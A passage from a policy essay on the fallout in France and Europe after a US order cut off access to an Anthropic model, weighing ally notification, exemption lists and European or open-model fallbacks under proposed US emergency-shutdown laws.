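The reaction in France crossed party lines. Christakis reports in *The Anthropic episode* that the MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch", Jordan Bardella on the right urged support for the French developer Mistral, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left spoke of a digital colony. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, warned that a nation that depends on others for technology can be unplugged overnight. A European Commission spokesperson said that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that such measures shouldn't discriminate against partners.

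Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the anger was understandable but the theory behind it was wrong. Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans, and export law happened to be the quickest tool they had. His account seems right, but an accidental loss of access is no easier for a French hospital to work around than a deliberate one. Christakis also rejects the idea that Europe is better off without such models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find vulnerabilities before attackers do.

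The US government could easily have notified allied governments. American officials spent most of that Friday talking to Anthropic, and calling the British or French government would not have delayed the letter. Even two hours' warning would let a security team save its work and move to another model. A public announcement would be riskier, because it would give anyone with a working jailbreak the same two hours to use it. The Kill Switch Act requires the company to notify users, which would include foreign ones, as soon as practicable after an order, but neither American bill's emergency provisions require advance notice to allied governments.

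Exemptions could help more when the danger comes from who is using the model. The organisations that got Mythos 5 back first, on June 26, were reportedly US companies and federal agencies. Officials could agree with allies in advance on a similar list of hospitals, banks and cyber-defence teams, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary write an order that leaves them connected. If the fault is in the model itself, an exemption would leave allies with a dangerous system, so they need a fallback that the same order can't reach. For some, that will mean a European model. CEPA warns that Chinese developers are gaining ground, and Washington can't switch off an openly released Chinese model that a ministry runs on its own servers.
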